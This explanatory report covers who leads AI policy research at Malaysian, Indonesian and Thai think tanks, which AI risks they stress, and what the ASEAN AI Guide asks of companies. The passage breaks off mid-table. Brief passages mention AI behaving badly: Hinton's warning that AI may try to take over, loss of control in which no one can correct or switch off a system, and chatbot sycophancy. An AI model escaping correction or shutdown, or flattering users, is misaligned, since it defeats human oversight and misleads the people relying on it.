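# Who leads AI and technology policy research at think tanks in Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam

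## Which institutes study AI policy, and who leads the work?

Southeast Asian think tanks with staff working on how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) include the Institute of Strategic and International Studies (ISIS) Malaysia in Kuala Lumpur, the Centre for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) Indonesia in Jakarta, and the Thailand Development Research Institute (TDRI) in Bangkok. CSIS Indonesia has no connection with the Washington centre of the same name. All three institutes cover public policy broadly, and their researchers study AI alongside older work on trade, elections, energy and, at TDRI, road safety.

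Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, the Philippines and Vietnam all belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which has had eleven members since Timor-Leste joined in 2025. ASEAN works by consensus and mostly through non-binding agreements. It has no counterpart to the European Commission, which can take a government to court for ignoring EU law. The Internet Governance Forum's *Rethinking Regional Responses to Scams* (2025), written by the organisers of a panel on online fraud, draws the same contrast. It describes EU countries as implementing regional agreements nationally, and Southeast Asian governments as prioritising flexible responses because the region's institutions vary too much in maturity to follow the EU model. It suggests that other regions without binding rules could learn from this approach, though some would be less optimistic about it.

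Governments in this position often begin with soft law, meaning voluntary principles or guidelines that carry no legal penalty. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, issued in 2024, is an example. Indonesia also started this way. Indra (2025) reported in *Democracy ‘under threat’ as generative AI distorts information* that the country's only AI rules in August 2025 were a temporary guideline on ethical use, which the then communications minister had issued as a circular in late 2023. Hard law means binding statutes and regulations that an authority can enforce. Malaysia's Online Safety Act 2025, which requires online platforms to protect child users, is an example from a related field. It had been in force for six months by June 2026, according to the programme of the Centre for Responsible Technology's *Responsible Technology Conference* (2026).

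Think tanks cannot make rules of either sort, but one way they can reach the people who do is track-two diplomacy. In these unofficial talks, researchers and officials acting in a private capacity develop ideas that feed into official diplomacy (track one). For example, ISIS Malaysia's *Activity Report 2025* describes two workshops on draft ASEAN guidelines for the safe use of social media. Four of the institute's researchers ran the first on 6 May 2025 to get comments on the draft, and held the second on 22 May to check that the revised draft was feasible in every member state. The workshops did not bind any government, but they helped prepare a text that governments could later take up.

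### ISIS Malaysia

ISIS Malaysia, founded on 8 April 1983, has a mandate to advance the country's strategic interests. It describes itself as an autonomous research organisation but has very close ties to the government. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim appointed its chairman, Mohd Faiz Abdullah, for three years from 17 February 2023, according to The Star's *Mohd Faiz Abdullah is new Isis Malaysia chairman*. Faiz also advises the prime minister, and in February 2025 he gave a presentation on Malaysia's diplomatic strategies at the cabinet's two-day retreat. His term was due to end in February 2026, but the conference programme of 15 June 2026 still lists him as executive chairman, so he evidently stayed on.

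Faiz came to the job from law, government advice and education. His biography in the Centre for Responsible Technology's *Our people* lists three decades of legal practice, five books and his time as founding dean of the Selangor Business School. Much of his current work is track-two, or unofficial, diplomacy. He co-chairs the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia-Pacific (CSCAP), a network of security think tanks, and represents Malaysia among the "experts and eminent persons" who advise the ASEAN Regional Forum, the bloc's security dialogue. In his speeches, he mentions AI as one of several strategic problems.

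The specialist is Farlina Said, who was director of the Cyber and Technology Policy programme in June 2026. Farlina has a master's degree in strategic studies from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore and a background in cybersecurity, particularly "cyber norms", the rules of conduct that states accept for themselves online. Farlina has presented Malaysia's views on that subject at the United Nations, chaired a CSCAP study group on international law in cyberspace, and contributed to ASEAN's official cybersecurity cooperation strategy for 2026–30. According to a speaker profile from Monash University Malaysia, Farlina has also organised dialogues on AI governance with Microsoft and MyDIGITAL, a Malaysian government agency for the digital economy.

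Farlina's AI work in 2025 still reflected a background in security. In April, Farlina convened a half-day meeting on military AI and what it means for Southeast Asia. A workshop on ASEAN's cybersecurity strategy followed in June in Siem Reap, Cambodia. In September, Farlina led Malaysian security agencies through a simulated cyber crisis, ahead of a workshop on AI and cross-border security.

As of June 2026, Harris Zainul is director of research, a position above the individual programmes. Harris trained in law and then in international studies and diplomacy, and works on the governance of large technology companies, online safety, and the effect of technology on human rights and democracy. Harris contributed to the social media workshops of May 2025 and to ISIS Malaysia's part in a September 2025 meeting on algorithmic bias and platform regulation, which it organised with the civil society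 group Architects of Diversity. Harris has also consulted with UNESCO, Google and TikTok.

Harris is a co-founder of the Centre for Responsible Technology (CERT), the newest part of the structure. ISIS Malaysia established CERT as an autonomous research centre, with "foundational support" from the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, the communications regulator. Its mandate covers technology's relationship with society, sustainability, safety and security. The centre's founding team has seven members:

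- Faiz, the only person under the heading of leadership;
- Harris, Farlina and the economist Calvin Cheng, who are the researchers;
- Rachel Priya for public affairs, Nyoomi Kamani for project management and Kristine Yap for communications.

The team list is undated, but Kamani joined ISIS Malaysia in August 2025, so the listed team can be no older than that.

No one on the list has the title of director of CERT, and its researchers all hold other posts at ISIS Malaysia. ISIS Malaysia's own people moderated all four sessions of the June 2026 conference on childhood in the digital age. Harris moderated the session on online safety, and Farlina the one on designing technology for the public good. Cheng, who heads the economics programme, took the session on technology in classrooms, and Tan Heang Lee, head of social policy, took the one on AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship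 or romance. CERT looks more like a shared label under which several programmes can work on technology together than a separate research staff.

CERT's independence deserves scrutiny because it studies how governments should regulate online platforms, and the regulator of those platforms helped found it. The regulator's deputy managing director spoke at the June conference, as did representatives of Google and Alibaba's research institute. These ties mean that CERT's researchers personally know many of the people whose decisions they assess, though none of this shows that anyone has steered the centre's findings.

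ISIS Malaysia researchers outside CERT's founding team have also written on AI. In October 2025 Samantha Khoo published a note on a "sovereign AI cloud", computing infrastructure that keeps national data and processing power inside Malaysia under government control. Hanson Chong studied which jobs AI puts most at risk and presented the findings at a World Bank seminar in April 2025.

### CSIS Indonesia

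CSIS Indonesia is older, and its relations with the state are now less comfortable. It marked its 55th anniversary on 1 September 2026. Lai (2026), reporting from the occasion in *CSIS at 55*, wrote that the space for expert voices in Indonesian policymaking seemed to be narrowing. Yose Rizal Damuri, the executive director, conceded that it "may be increasingly difficult for us to offer our views", but said the institute would carry on and expand the range of subjects it covers, including rapid technological development. Harry Tjan Silalahi chairs the board of trustees, and Jusuf Wanandi is vice chair.

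Ministers still speak at CSIS Indonesia's events on AI. Communications minister Meutya Hafid spoke at its symposium on generative AI in August 2025, which Universitas Gadjah Mada described in *Internet Penetration Still a Challenge for Generative AI Development in Rural Indonesia*. Stella Christie, the vice minister for higher education, science and technology, gave the keynote at a CSIS event on AI governance on 22 April 2026, which Yuniar A. covered in *Indonesia must focus on the problems AI is meant to solve*.

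CSIS Indonesia does this work without a technology department. *Our Departments* lists only Economics, International Relations, and Politics and Social Change. The list is weak evidence on its own because it comes from a trial version of the institute's website, which carries a warning that it may contain dummy content. However, staff biographies published elsewhere confirm two of the three departments, and none mentions a technology department.

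CSIS Indonesia instead has the Safer Internet Lab (SAIL), a research programme it runs with Google on disinformation, scams and other online harms. SAIL belongs to the Department of Politics and Social Change, according to *Rifqi Rachman*, a profile of one of the lab's researchers published by IDOS, a German development institute that hosted him. Indra dated the lab's start to 2024, but the lab's own entry for a 2024 session of the Internet Governance Forum, the yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy, gives 2022 as the founding year. The earlier date must be right, since SAIL introduced itself at the forum in 2023, according to the same entry.

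A department of politics took in the lab because Indonesia was preparing for its 2024 election. Beltsazar Krisetya, one of the lab's researchers, described how the work began at the forum's 2025 meeting (transcript in Digital Watch's *Lightning Talk #7 Privacy Redefined*, 2025). The team wanted to know how political "buzzers", who run online influence campaigns, organise themselves into a small industry. It also surveyed voters across the country to find out whether they still believed false stories that had circulated ten years before, and studied how platforms decide what to remove. The lab later began studying AI as a tool for deception, and by 2025 it was working on deepfakes in online fraud, foreign information manipulation and the effect of generative AI on democracy.

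Arya Fernandes heads the department. The forum's 2024 listing gives him that title, as does The Jakarta Post's January 2026 article *Indonesia may face rising instability in 2026* (2026). He is mainly an analyst of Indonesian politics, and the article quotes him on slow reform of the bureaucracy and the legal system. He also speaks for the lab's work. At the August 2025 symposium, he said he hoped the discussion would offer "fresh perspectives" to the officials then drafting Indonesia's first national AI roadmap.

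Krisetya has been the lab's most visible researcher. The International Institute of Communications' *Beltsazar Krisetya* lists him as SAIL principal researcher. His earlier projects covered disinformation, data privacy and cybersecurity. IPIE's *Beltsazar Krisetya* mentions collaborations with Google, Meta and the foundation Luminate, and EU-funded research at the University of Hamburg. He may no longer be in Jakarta. Fulcrum, the commentary site of a Singapore institute where he was a visiting fellow, describes him in *Beltsazar Krisetya* as a doctoral student at University College London and a CSIS researcher on study leave. None of these profiles is dated.

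Pieter Pandie appeared with the SAIL team at the forum in 2024 and 2025, but he works in a different department. CSIS Indonesia's *Pieter Pandie* and IPS Journal's *Pieter Pandie* both place him in International Relations, with an interest in defence policy and great-power relations. Before CSIS he worked for the special staff of Indonesia's president. His presence at the forum makes sense because the lab studies foreign manipulation, which is as much about geopolitics as technology.

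It is unclear who runs SAIL now. Its entries for the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, including the forum's *Safer Internet Lab Progressing Against Disinformation* (2025), list several staff members but no director. They include Joanna Octavia, a researcher who also taught at University College London, and Patricia Larasgita, the dissemination coordinator. By February 2026 the lab also had an associate researcher, Alia Yofira Karunian, whose main post was at a feminist technology collective in Jakarta, according to Salzburg Global's *Alia Yofira Karunian*. Arya, as head of the host department, is the most senior person with a documented connection to the lab, but it is unclear whether he directs it day to day.

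### TDRI

TDRI is a private non-profit foundation whose work with the Thai state resembles consulting more than diplomacy. Its teams review laws, draft guidelines and assess policies, often for a ministry or agency. One team worked for the digital economy ministry on guidelines to accompany Thailand's 2019 personal data law, and another proposed licensing criteria for foreign satellites.

The satellite study came from the team that also handles AI, Digital Law and Infrastructure Regulation. *Transportation and Logistic Policy*, a TDRI web page that describes the institute's research teams despite its title, lists the team's subjects as technology governance, data privacy, cybersecurity, intellectual property and national infrastructure. Saliltorn Thongmeensuk introduces the team on the page, which is undated and gives no job title for Saliltorn. Saliltorn probably leads the team, because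 each team on the page has one senior researcher speaking for it.

The first of the team's projects covers drafting laws on the use of AI and assessing their likely effects. The researchers study how other countries regulate AI and aim to recommend rules for Thailand that address the risks while leaving room for innovation. TDRI describes the project as a preparatory step towards carrying out Thailand's National Artificial Intelligence Action Plan (2022–2027).

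Gunn Jiravuttipong, a TDRI research fellow, wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, on how rules for competition in digital markets spread from country to country, according to an undated biography from the Platform Cooperativism Consortium. The work of TDRI's teams also appears to overlap. Two other legal teams, Law for Development and Law Reform, list projects on personal data protection, and the transport team mentions digital technology law in its description.

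TDRI also has a Big Data team, introduced by Tossapol Pomsuwan. Its members are programmers who use AI as a research tool, while Saliltorn's team studies how Thailand should regulate AI. The programmers have analysed job advertisements from more than ten websites to see which skills Thai employers want. They also planned to use software to read listed companies' sustainability reports, which took researchers a lot of time to do themselves.

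### The Philippines and Vietnam

Two of the four natural counterparts in the Philippines and Vietnam are state bodies: the Philippine Institute for Development Studies, a government research institute, and the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, which belongs to the foreign ministry. The other two, the Stratbase ADR Institute in Manila and the Institute for Policy Studies and Media Development in Hanoi, are non-governmental. It is unclear who leads AI work at any of the four, or whether such posts exist, so comparisons between institutes can cover only Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. This lack of information does not show that Philippine and Vietnamese researchers neglect the subject.

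### Three ways to house the work

| Institute | Unit | Lead | Title | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS Malaysia | Cyber and Technology Policy programme | Farlina Said | Director | June 2026 |
| ISIS Malaysia | All research programmes | Harris Zainul | Director of Research | June 2026 |
| ISIS Malaysia | CERT | Mohd Faiz Abdullah | Executive Chairman of ISIS Malaysia; no separate CERT title | June 2026 (title); undated (CERT role) |
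| CSIS Indonesia | Whole institute | Yose Rizal Damuri | Executive Director | September 2026 |
| CSIS Indonesia | Department of Politics and Social Change, home of SAIL | Arya Fernandes | Head of department | January 2026 |
| CSIS Indonesia | SAIL | Not established | Not established | n/a |
| TDRI | Digital Law and Infrastructure Regulation | Saliltorn Thongmeensuk | None given | Undated |

ISIS Malaysia has a dedicated programme with its own director, so it is the easiest of the three for outsiders to deal with. A ministry or foreign institute that wants a Malaysian view on AI knows whom to ask, and if Farlina left, ISIS would have a post to fill. However, the programme also covers cybersecurity, and the events of 2025 suggest that security questions take up much of its time.

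A funded project inside another department, the CSIS Indonesia model, is more flexible. SAIL could borrow Pandie from International Relations, take on associates who work mainly elsewhere, and move from elections to scams without restructuring the institute. But such a project is harder to make permanent, a problem Krisetya has described himself. SAIL's team surveyed between 200 and 300 Indonesian officials, platform employees and members of civil society about what stood in the way of lasting collaboration. Respondents cited conflicting priorities and the lack of any institutional mechanism to keep joint work going. Krisetya concluded that most such partnerships in Indonesia remain "ad hoc and temporal", and he counted SAIL among the initiatives he was describing. The lab has, however, already lasted two years beyond the election that prompted it.

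TDRI has assigned AI policy to lawyers. Their team treats AI as one of several subjects that need sound regulation, along with satellites and product standards, and aims its work at the people who draft Thai legislation. The work is therefore closer to binding law than a track-two workshop can be. It is also tied to Thailand's legislative timetable, and none of the team's listed projects deals with ASEAN.

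## Which AI risks do these researchers put first?

Researchers at these institutes write mostly about harms that people in Southeast Asia already face: online scams, disinformation, job losses, and dependence on foreign-owned technology. A more distant risk is loss of control, in which an advanced AI system acts against human wishes and nobody can correct it or switch it off. ISIS Malaysia has raised this possibility in print, but its advice to government concerns the nearer harms. The Safer Internet Lab (SAIL) at CSIS Indonesia studies people who use AI to deceive others.

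### Takeover in the foreword, nearer harms in the advice

ISIS Malaysia's main work on the subject is *Future of Malaysia's AI governance*, a November 2024 white paper by Farlina Said and Farah Nabilah, an analyst at the institute. The paper starts from the question "How should Malaysia govern AI?"

In his foreword, the institute's chairman, Mohd Faiz Abdullah, cites Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, for the "chilling" view that AI may try to take over in five to 20 years. Faiz adds that human oversight becomes more complicated as AI systems train other AI systems. In the same paragraph, however, he turns to job losses and inequality, and then warns that a country that stays "on the path of caution" could miss the economic gains. He writes that Malaysia should not accept that.

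None of the paper's recommendations mentions AI takeover. Said and Nabilah sort AI into narrow, general and superintelligent systems, and place most products on the market in 2024, including ChatGPT, in the narrow class. ChatGPT fits that class poorly, since it could already write code, translate and summarise documents in 2024. But the classification helps explain the paper's priorities, because it makes general and superintelligent AI seem like concerns for later.

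Most of the harms these researchers describe in detail have already happened somewhere. Amazon's hiring system discriminated against women. An automated debt collection scheme that the Australian government introduced in 2015 wrongly flagged more than 381,000 people. The researchers also discuss deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio), facial recognition that could support a surveillance state, and the difficulty of deciding who is liable when an AI product hurts someone. They cite the Malaysian human resources ministry's estimate that AI and other technologies could displace up to 600,000 workers in ten industries. They also see a risk of dependence on a few developed countries, which may control the large "foundation" models that others build on, and note that 118 countries belong to none of seven major international AI initiatives outside the United Nations.

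They suggest that governance should begin with AI that can draw inferences from data, affects the virtual and physical worlds, and can train other systems. If a regulator required all three properties, it would miss some of the paper's own examples, because a hiring tool or a debt calculator does not have to train other systems.

The paper grew out of a workshop on 27 June 2024, which ISIS Malaysia organised with the government agency MyDIGITAL and with support from Microsoft. It brought together 39 people from government, universities, business and civil society. They split into groups on institutions, law and the wider AI "ecosystem", and voted on challenges and solutions. Said and Nabilah then made four main recommendations:

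1. **No hasty legislation.** Malaysia should first work out which harms are unacceptable and where existing law falls short. A high-level task force could do this, while ministries strengthen current statutes on crime and discrimination.
2. **One lead policymaking body.** Several ministries and agencies run AI programmes with little connection between them. A single body should take stock of these policies, coordinate them and set a national direction, while regulators in each sector write detailed guidance.
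3. **A national AI safety institute.** It would test systems in a controlled setting before wide release, keep a record of harms and advise the government. It could start small, building on an existing testing programme under the science ministry.
4. **A data governance and ethics centre.** It would find ways to share data for AI development while protecting privacy. Because a physical centre costs money, a national data strategy could come first.

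The votes support some of these proposals more than others. The data centre won seven votes, the most of any solution in the institutions group. "New hard law" was on the legal group's list of ideals but got no votes, although three votes in the ecosystem group went to a minimal legal framework backed by standards. The AI safety institute was not on any list. It addresses a concern participants had, since they ranked the meaning of AI safety in a local context as their top challenge, but the idea of an institute seems to come from the paper rather than from them.

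The advice against haste draws on Europe's experience with its data protection law, the GDPR. Said and Nabilah cite research that the law mainly helped larger firms, because of compliance costs and people's greater trust in big companies. That worry is reasonable for a country trying to grow AI start-ups, but waiting also has risks, some of which they describe. Malaysia's personal data law exempts the government, so it might not prevent bias in official algorithms, and they consider the laws that protect children insufficient against deepfakes. Microsoft, which supported the workshop and commented on the paper, has an interest in how Malaysia regulates AI. Nothing in the paper suggests that Microsoft dictated the conclusion, and the participants who voted included officials from several regulators.

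Rachel Gong and Tan Jun-E attended the workshop from the Khazanah Research Institute, another Malaysian think tank. In *Malaysia's Role in Global AI Governance*, Gong (2025) is more supportive of regulation. Gong was responding to the US vice president, J.D. Vance, who had told a summit in France that excessive rules would stifle innovation and that America would champion AI free of ideological bias. Gong argues that no such AI exists, because developers' values and social history enter a system through its code, its training data and the way people correct its outputs. Gong wants an "agile" framework that combines laws with best practices and can change with the technology. Gong also argues that Malaysia should settle its own position on problems such as AI-generated content on social media, then take what it has learned to international talks.

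One practical argument for this order of work is that Malaysian officials can act on a biased algorithm or a fake video now, while a handful of foreign companies make most of the decisions about how to build the most advanced systems. The best reply is that a government needs time to build the expertise to judge those systems, so it must start before a disaster. A safety institute could both address current harms and build that expertise. Said and Nabilah want theirs to study how AI systems are trained and whether they behave as intended, which is close to what researchers on loss of control want to know. However, their plan also relies on a record of past harms, which would give little warning of new kinds of harm.

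### Elections and foreign influence

In a study of how Southeast Asian countries respond to disinformation, SAIL found that disinformation was growing alongside technologies such as AI and called for better fact-checking and literacy, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI-fueled disinformation in Southeast Asia shows need for fact-checking literacy* (2024). Beltsazar Krisetya was more doubtful about literacy programmes at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum. He said there is "a thin line" between educating users and leaving them to judge for themselves what is true, according to Digital Watch's transcript. He also wanted governments and platforms to stop false material closer to its source.

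Krisetya presented several studies, including one on how far generative AI had affected elections and whether electoral and technology laws were ready for it. The team interviewed people in about ten places in the Asia-Pacific, including Indonesia, the Philippines, Malaysia, Australia, South Korea and Taiwan. It found that legal responses were patchy. Civil society groups were doing much of the work against AI-made disinformation, but they lacked stable funding and had weak partnerships with the state. The interviews provide evidence about how prepared these places were, but they cannot show how many voters a deepfake persuaded or whether it changed a result.

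Indonesia's 2024 election supplied examples of what the authorities had to deal with. Pieter Pandie described three in Digital Watch's *Day 0 Event #75 Addressing Information Manipulation in Southeast Asia* (2024):

- a video in which a dead former president endorsed a candidate;
- a convincing audio clip of a quarrel between a candidate and the head of the party backing him;
- a recording of a candidate giving a speech in fluent Arabic, a language he did not speak fluently.

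False material in earlier elections had mostly been text and still images. Pandie said the election authorities were still using their 2019 approach. Most of the disinformation came from inside the country, and political actors had paid for some of it.

Any law against such material would have to define it, and SAIL's survey of people who work on the problem in Indonesia suggests that agreeing on a definition would be hard. Respondents differed on whether satire, pseudoscience and propaganda count as misinformation. They rated fact-checkers and civil society groups highest for performance and transparency, and thought the communications ministry, the election authorities and the platforms could do better. Pandie warned that government measures often restrict free expression without dealing with the disinformation. Indra reported that experts at SAIL's August 2025 symposium wanted officials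 to act immediately on AI and democracy, but the lab's own research gives reasons to be careful about how they act.

SAIL has also published *GenAI and Electoral Disinformation*, a peer-reviewed report on the Philippines by Maria Elize Mendoza and Aries Arugay, who both teach at the University of the Philippines. SAIL presented parts of the report at the June 2025 forum.

Mendoza had already described the Philippine problem at the December 2024 session, and AI was a fairly small part of it. Video bloggers and influencers reach millions of people and are not bound by the rules that cover journalists. Mendoza said there was evidence that politicians had hired some of them for millions of pesos. Much of what they publish is based on true facts, which they can exaggerate or twist to suit a political agenda. AI had begun to add to this, for example with a fake audio clip of President Ferdinand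 Marcos Jr. ordering an attack on China. The election commission issued guidelines on AI in September 2024, which Mendoza considered very late for a vote in May 2025. If Mendoza is right, a ban on deepfakes alone would leave most of this industry in place, because it was already thriving before generative AI gave it new tools.

Another of the lab's projects covers foreign information manipulation and interference, meaning deceptive or covert attempts by outside actors to shape a country's public debate. Pandie and colleagues built a database of cases in ten Southeast Asian countries between 2019 and 2024, using public sources and drawing lessons from Taiwan and Australia. They sorted the cases into three types: influence through traditional media, such as paying a journalist; influence through digital media, often with networks of fake accounts; and offline influence through diplomacy or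 investment.

The team's early findings showed that most disinformation from 2019 to 2021 was domestic. For 2022 to 2024, the team found more reports of foreign operations and a wider range of actors, including China, Russia, Iran and the United States. Pandie linked the change to great-power rivalry and to wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Updated figures that Krisetya presented in 2025 showed a spike in 2022 and a rising trend overall.

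The team acknowledged a serious weakness in the data. Because the team was small and relied mainly on English-language sources, it struggled to find cases in countries such as Cambodia and Laos. Governments in the region also rarely name a foreign culprit. The database therefore includes only cases that someone noticed and reported, mostly in English. Some of the increase after 2022 could reflect greater interest in the subject after the war in Ukraine began, though that probably doesn't explain all of it.

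Governments do not agree that foreign manipulation is a threat. Pandie said some tolerate it because it does not endanger the people in power. Bich Tran, then a researcher at the National University of Singapore, said at the same session that Vietnam's government takes it very seriously but defines it in its own way. The government worries about Chinese falsehoods on the South China Sea and about "peaceful evolution", its term for outside efforts to change the regime without force. In practice it applies that term to almost any criticism of the Communist Party. The defence ministry set up Task Force 47 in 2016 to counter "wrong views" online. Tran said people in Vietnam can read Chinese state media in Vietnamese but cannot access the BBC, partly because the government expects readers to disbelieve what China says about the sea. A regional agreement against "foreign manipulation" would have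 to cover both this meaning and Pandie's, which seems hard to do in one text.

### Scams

The Malaysian and Indonesian researchers' interests overlap most on scams. SAIL treats scams as financial disinformation. At the 2025 forum, Krisetya gave the example of a company treasurer who transferred a huge sum after criminals used a deepfake on a Zoom call. He thought overconfidence was common to different kinds of scam. In Singapore, young people tend to overrate their ability to spot scams, and 30% of victims are aged 29 or under. That figure undercuts the idea that only people with poor digital skills fall for scams, though it doesn't show that young people are at greater risk than older people. In South Korea, language barriers make foreign-born residents vulnerable. Krisetya also criticised authorities for focusing more on lost money than on the psychological and physical harm that romance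 scams cause.

In *Strengthening Indonesia's Regulatory and Coordination Framework to Address Online Frauds and Scams*, Fauri, also at CSIS Indonesia, blames gaps in data governance and poor coordination between agencies, and proposes centralised support for victims. CSIS and SAIL also helped convene a meeting of officials, companies and civil society in Jakarta in October 2025, described in the Tech for Good Institute's *Building Resilience Against Online Frauds and Scams in Southeast Asia* (2025).

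Farlina's June 2026 essay explains why regional coordination is so difficult. It appeared in a CSIS Indonesia collection, Mantong, Rafitrandi and Kharisma's *Outlook of 2026 ASEAN and Related Summits* (2026), with funding from South Korea's mission to ASEAN. She cites an industry survey in which nearly one in ten consumers across Southeast Asia fell victim to a digital scam in 2024. A single scam can involve stolen passwords, a fake romance and a bank transfer, and different authorities handle each part. A computer emergency team can deal with malicious software but may have no power to pursue the fraud that follows.

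ASEAN repeats this division on a larger scale. It organises its work into three "communities", and each has part of the problem:

| ASEAN community | Who works there | What it has produced |
|---|---|---|
| Political-Security | Police and agencies against cross-border crime | Declarations on cybercrime (2017) and on cybercrime and online scams (2025) |
| Economic | Network security, telecoms and digital bodies | A guide to anti-scam policies (January 2026) |
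| Socio-Cultural | Bodies for information policy and digital literacy | A framework for citizens' digital readiness (2021) |

ASEAN's 2017 cybersecurity strategy explicitly excluded cybercrime. Farlina argues that information therefore doesn't reach the people who could act on it, and that criminals can exploit the gaps.

Farlina proposes that governments classify scams not only by method but also by intended target, platform, how much AI helps, and regional factors such as human trafficking and the labour migration policies that feed scam compounds. She also wants ASEAN to create a dedicated platform to coordinate its members, so that they could collectively press social media companies to comply with rules. Her diagnosis is convincing, but the essay offers little evidence about AI itself. Farlina says AI makes the threat worse but doesn't estimate how many scams use it, though her proposed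 classification would help to produce such an estimate.

The collection's editors, Mantong and colleagues, are less hopeful about the remedy. They note in their introduction that ideas like hers have circulated for years, and they blame political hesitation and institutional inertia for the lack of progress. A year earlier, SAIL had been more positive about the region's loose arrangements in its panel proposal for the Internet Governance Forum. Both views may be right, because informal contacts can help officials who already know each other act quickly but are less useful to a victim whose case falls between two agencies' responsibilities.

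AI could also help to catch scammers. In an article for the security network CSCAP, Manantan (2026) examines generative AI as both a cause of scams and a defence against them. Manantan wants AI companies to contribute measurably to preventing the misuse of their models. This would put some of the burden on developers, whereas most of the proposals above concern governments, platforms and users.

### Dependence, sentience and authority

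ISIS Malaysia's conference of 12–13 October 2026 covered more unusual topics. Its programme, *Realising an AI nation* (2026), indicates what the organisers wanted to discuss but is not a statement of the institute's views.

Harris Zainul moderated one session on the prospects for sentience, the capacity to feel, in AI systems and what governance and security measures would suit sentient AI. The listed speaker was Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute. The session also covered whether AI systems themselves could bear more responsibility for preventing harm. These questions are more speculative than anything in the 2024 recommendations, but they differ from Hinton's because whether a system is sentient doesn't determine whether it could escape human control.

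Farlina's session dealt with "digital colonisation", in which countries with little technology of their own come to depend on foreign platforms and developers. The session built on a concern in the white paper, whose workshop participants had given six votes to "sovereign" Malaysian AI for high-risk uses. The panel included a researcher from South Korea's AI safety institute and a manager from Huawei, the Chinese technology company whose AI laboratory was also on the list of site visits. Participants could therefore question a major foreign supplier directly, though Huawei was unlikely to be strongly critical of dependence on foreign technology.

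A third session, with a moderator from Microsoft, looked at AI as a "voice of reason". The organisers asked what happens to trust and accountability when people stop examining a machine's reasoning critically, and whether sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, makes this worse. This concern connects the near-term and long-term worries, because people could gradually and voluntarily hand over important decisions without any system trying to take over.

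The programme also returned to regulation with Samantha Khoo's panel, which included Tan Jun-E and asked whether the lack of "binding, coordinated AI safety governance" weakens Southeast Asia's control over technologies that shape its economies and security. In 2024 Said and Nabilah had advised Malaysia to take its time over hard law. The panel's question suggests that the institute now thinks going without binding rules could weaken sovereignty, though it does not reverse the earlier advice.

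## What does the ASEAN Guide ask for, and are voluntary rules enough?

ASEAN's digital ministers adopted the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics on 2 February 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Principles and design requirements in ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. Most of the guide is for organisations that build AI systems ("developers") or put them to use ("deployers") outside the military, and two shorter parts are for policymakers (ASEAN, 2024).

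The Guide deals with "traditional" AI, meaning software that sorts, recommends or predicts, such as a program that estimates whether a borrower will repay. It covers generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound, in only a few pages near the end, where it lists six groups of risks, including deepfakes and leaks of private data, and recommends that ASEAN write further guidance. The Guide was already behind the technology when ministers adopted it, because ChatGPT had been public for more than a year.

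All the member states developed the Guide together, but it draws heavily on Singapore's work. The Guide adapts its risk-assessment template from one by Singapore's data protection regulator. Three of the six organisations in its case studies are Singaporean, and the others are Gojek from Indonesia, the Aboitiz Group from the Philippines and the consultancy EY. There is no Malaysian, Thai or Vietnamese example.

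### Seven principles and four steps

The framework starts from seven principles:

- transparency and explainability: people should know when AI plays a part in a decision, and what drove the result;
- fairness and equity: systems should not deepen existing discrimination, and deployers should test them regularly for bias;
- security and safety: organisations should reduce known risks, guard against attacks and let a person step in to prevent harm;
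- human-centricity: AI should benefit people and not manipulate them;
- privacy and data governance: organisations should control who can use personal data, and how;
- accountability and integrity: the deployer answers for what its system decides and corrects errors;
- robustness and reliability: systems should cope with faults and unexpected input.

Few companies would object to any of these. The four steps that follow are more demanding because they tell a company what to do.

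The company begins with internal governance, deciding who is responsible for its AI systems. It can set up an ethics committee with members from law, technology and other fields, or extend an existing risk committee, and send riskier cases to more senior people. At Aboitiz, a management committee vets every AI-related decision. ASEAN accepts that a small firm may not have the staff for a dedicated committee.

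Next, the company decides how much control people should keep. It estimates how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be, then chooses among three arrangements. With a "human-in-the-loop", the system only recommends and a person decides. With a "human-over-the-loop", the system acts while a person supervises and can intervene. With a "human-out-of-the-loop", the system acts and nobody can override it, as when a shopping site recommends products. The Guide sets no numerical thresholds, because what counts as harm varies between industries. The choice also depends on what is feasible, since nobody could approve each order in high-speed trading.

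Operations management covers the system's whole life: defining the problem, collecting data, building the model and monitoring it in use. The company should assess risks before it collects any data, record where the data came from and how it changed, and test results for different groups of people. It should keep checking the model after launch, because the data the model receives can become different from the data it was trained on.

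The last step is communicating with users. Deployers should tell users that AI is involved and give them a way to complain. If a fully automated decision seriously affects someone, deployers should offer review by a person. They should also consider letting people opt out.

The ASEAN Guide groups its advice to national governments under five headings: train workers, support start-ups, invest in research, encourage businesses to adopt AI governance tools, and make the public more aware of AI's effects. None of the headings concerns legislation or enforcement. For the region, the Guide proposes a working group on AI governance, guidance on generative AI and a collection of case studies.

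### A bank's loan model

The Guide leaves a lot to a company's judgement. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen personal loan applications, and 40,000 of the people who apply in a year would repay. If the model wrongly turns down 1,200 of them, or 3%, the probability of harm looks low.

Now suppose that 10,000 of those reliable applicants are self-employed, and that the model learned mostly from the records of salaried workers. It wrongly rejects 900 of the self-employed (9%) and 300 of the other 30,000 (1%). The average hides how much worse the model does for the self-employed. The Guide calls the cause "representation bias" and recommends testing different groups separately, which should reveal the difference. But the bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it might have to lend to a small random sample of them to measure these error rates.

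Severity depends on how a refusal affects people's livelihoods and whether they can undo the damage. Someone who needs the money to keep a business open and cannot borrow elsewhere could lose a great deal, so the bank should rate the severity as high. Under the Guide's definition, high severity alone makes a system high-risk. However, another passage recommends a human-in-the-loop for systems where both severity and probability are high. A bank that wanted to automate everything could cite its 3% average and claim that the recommendation did not apply.

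On the more cautious reading, a loan officer should make each decision, with the model's score as one input. This only helps if the officer has time to think. ASEAN warns of "automation bias", where people get so used to a system being right that they approve its output without checking it.

Applied to this bank, the steps and the template in the Guide's annex would produce roughly the following records:

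| Step | What the bank does | What it should record |
|---|---|---|
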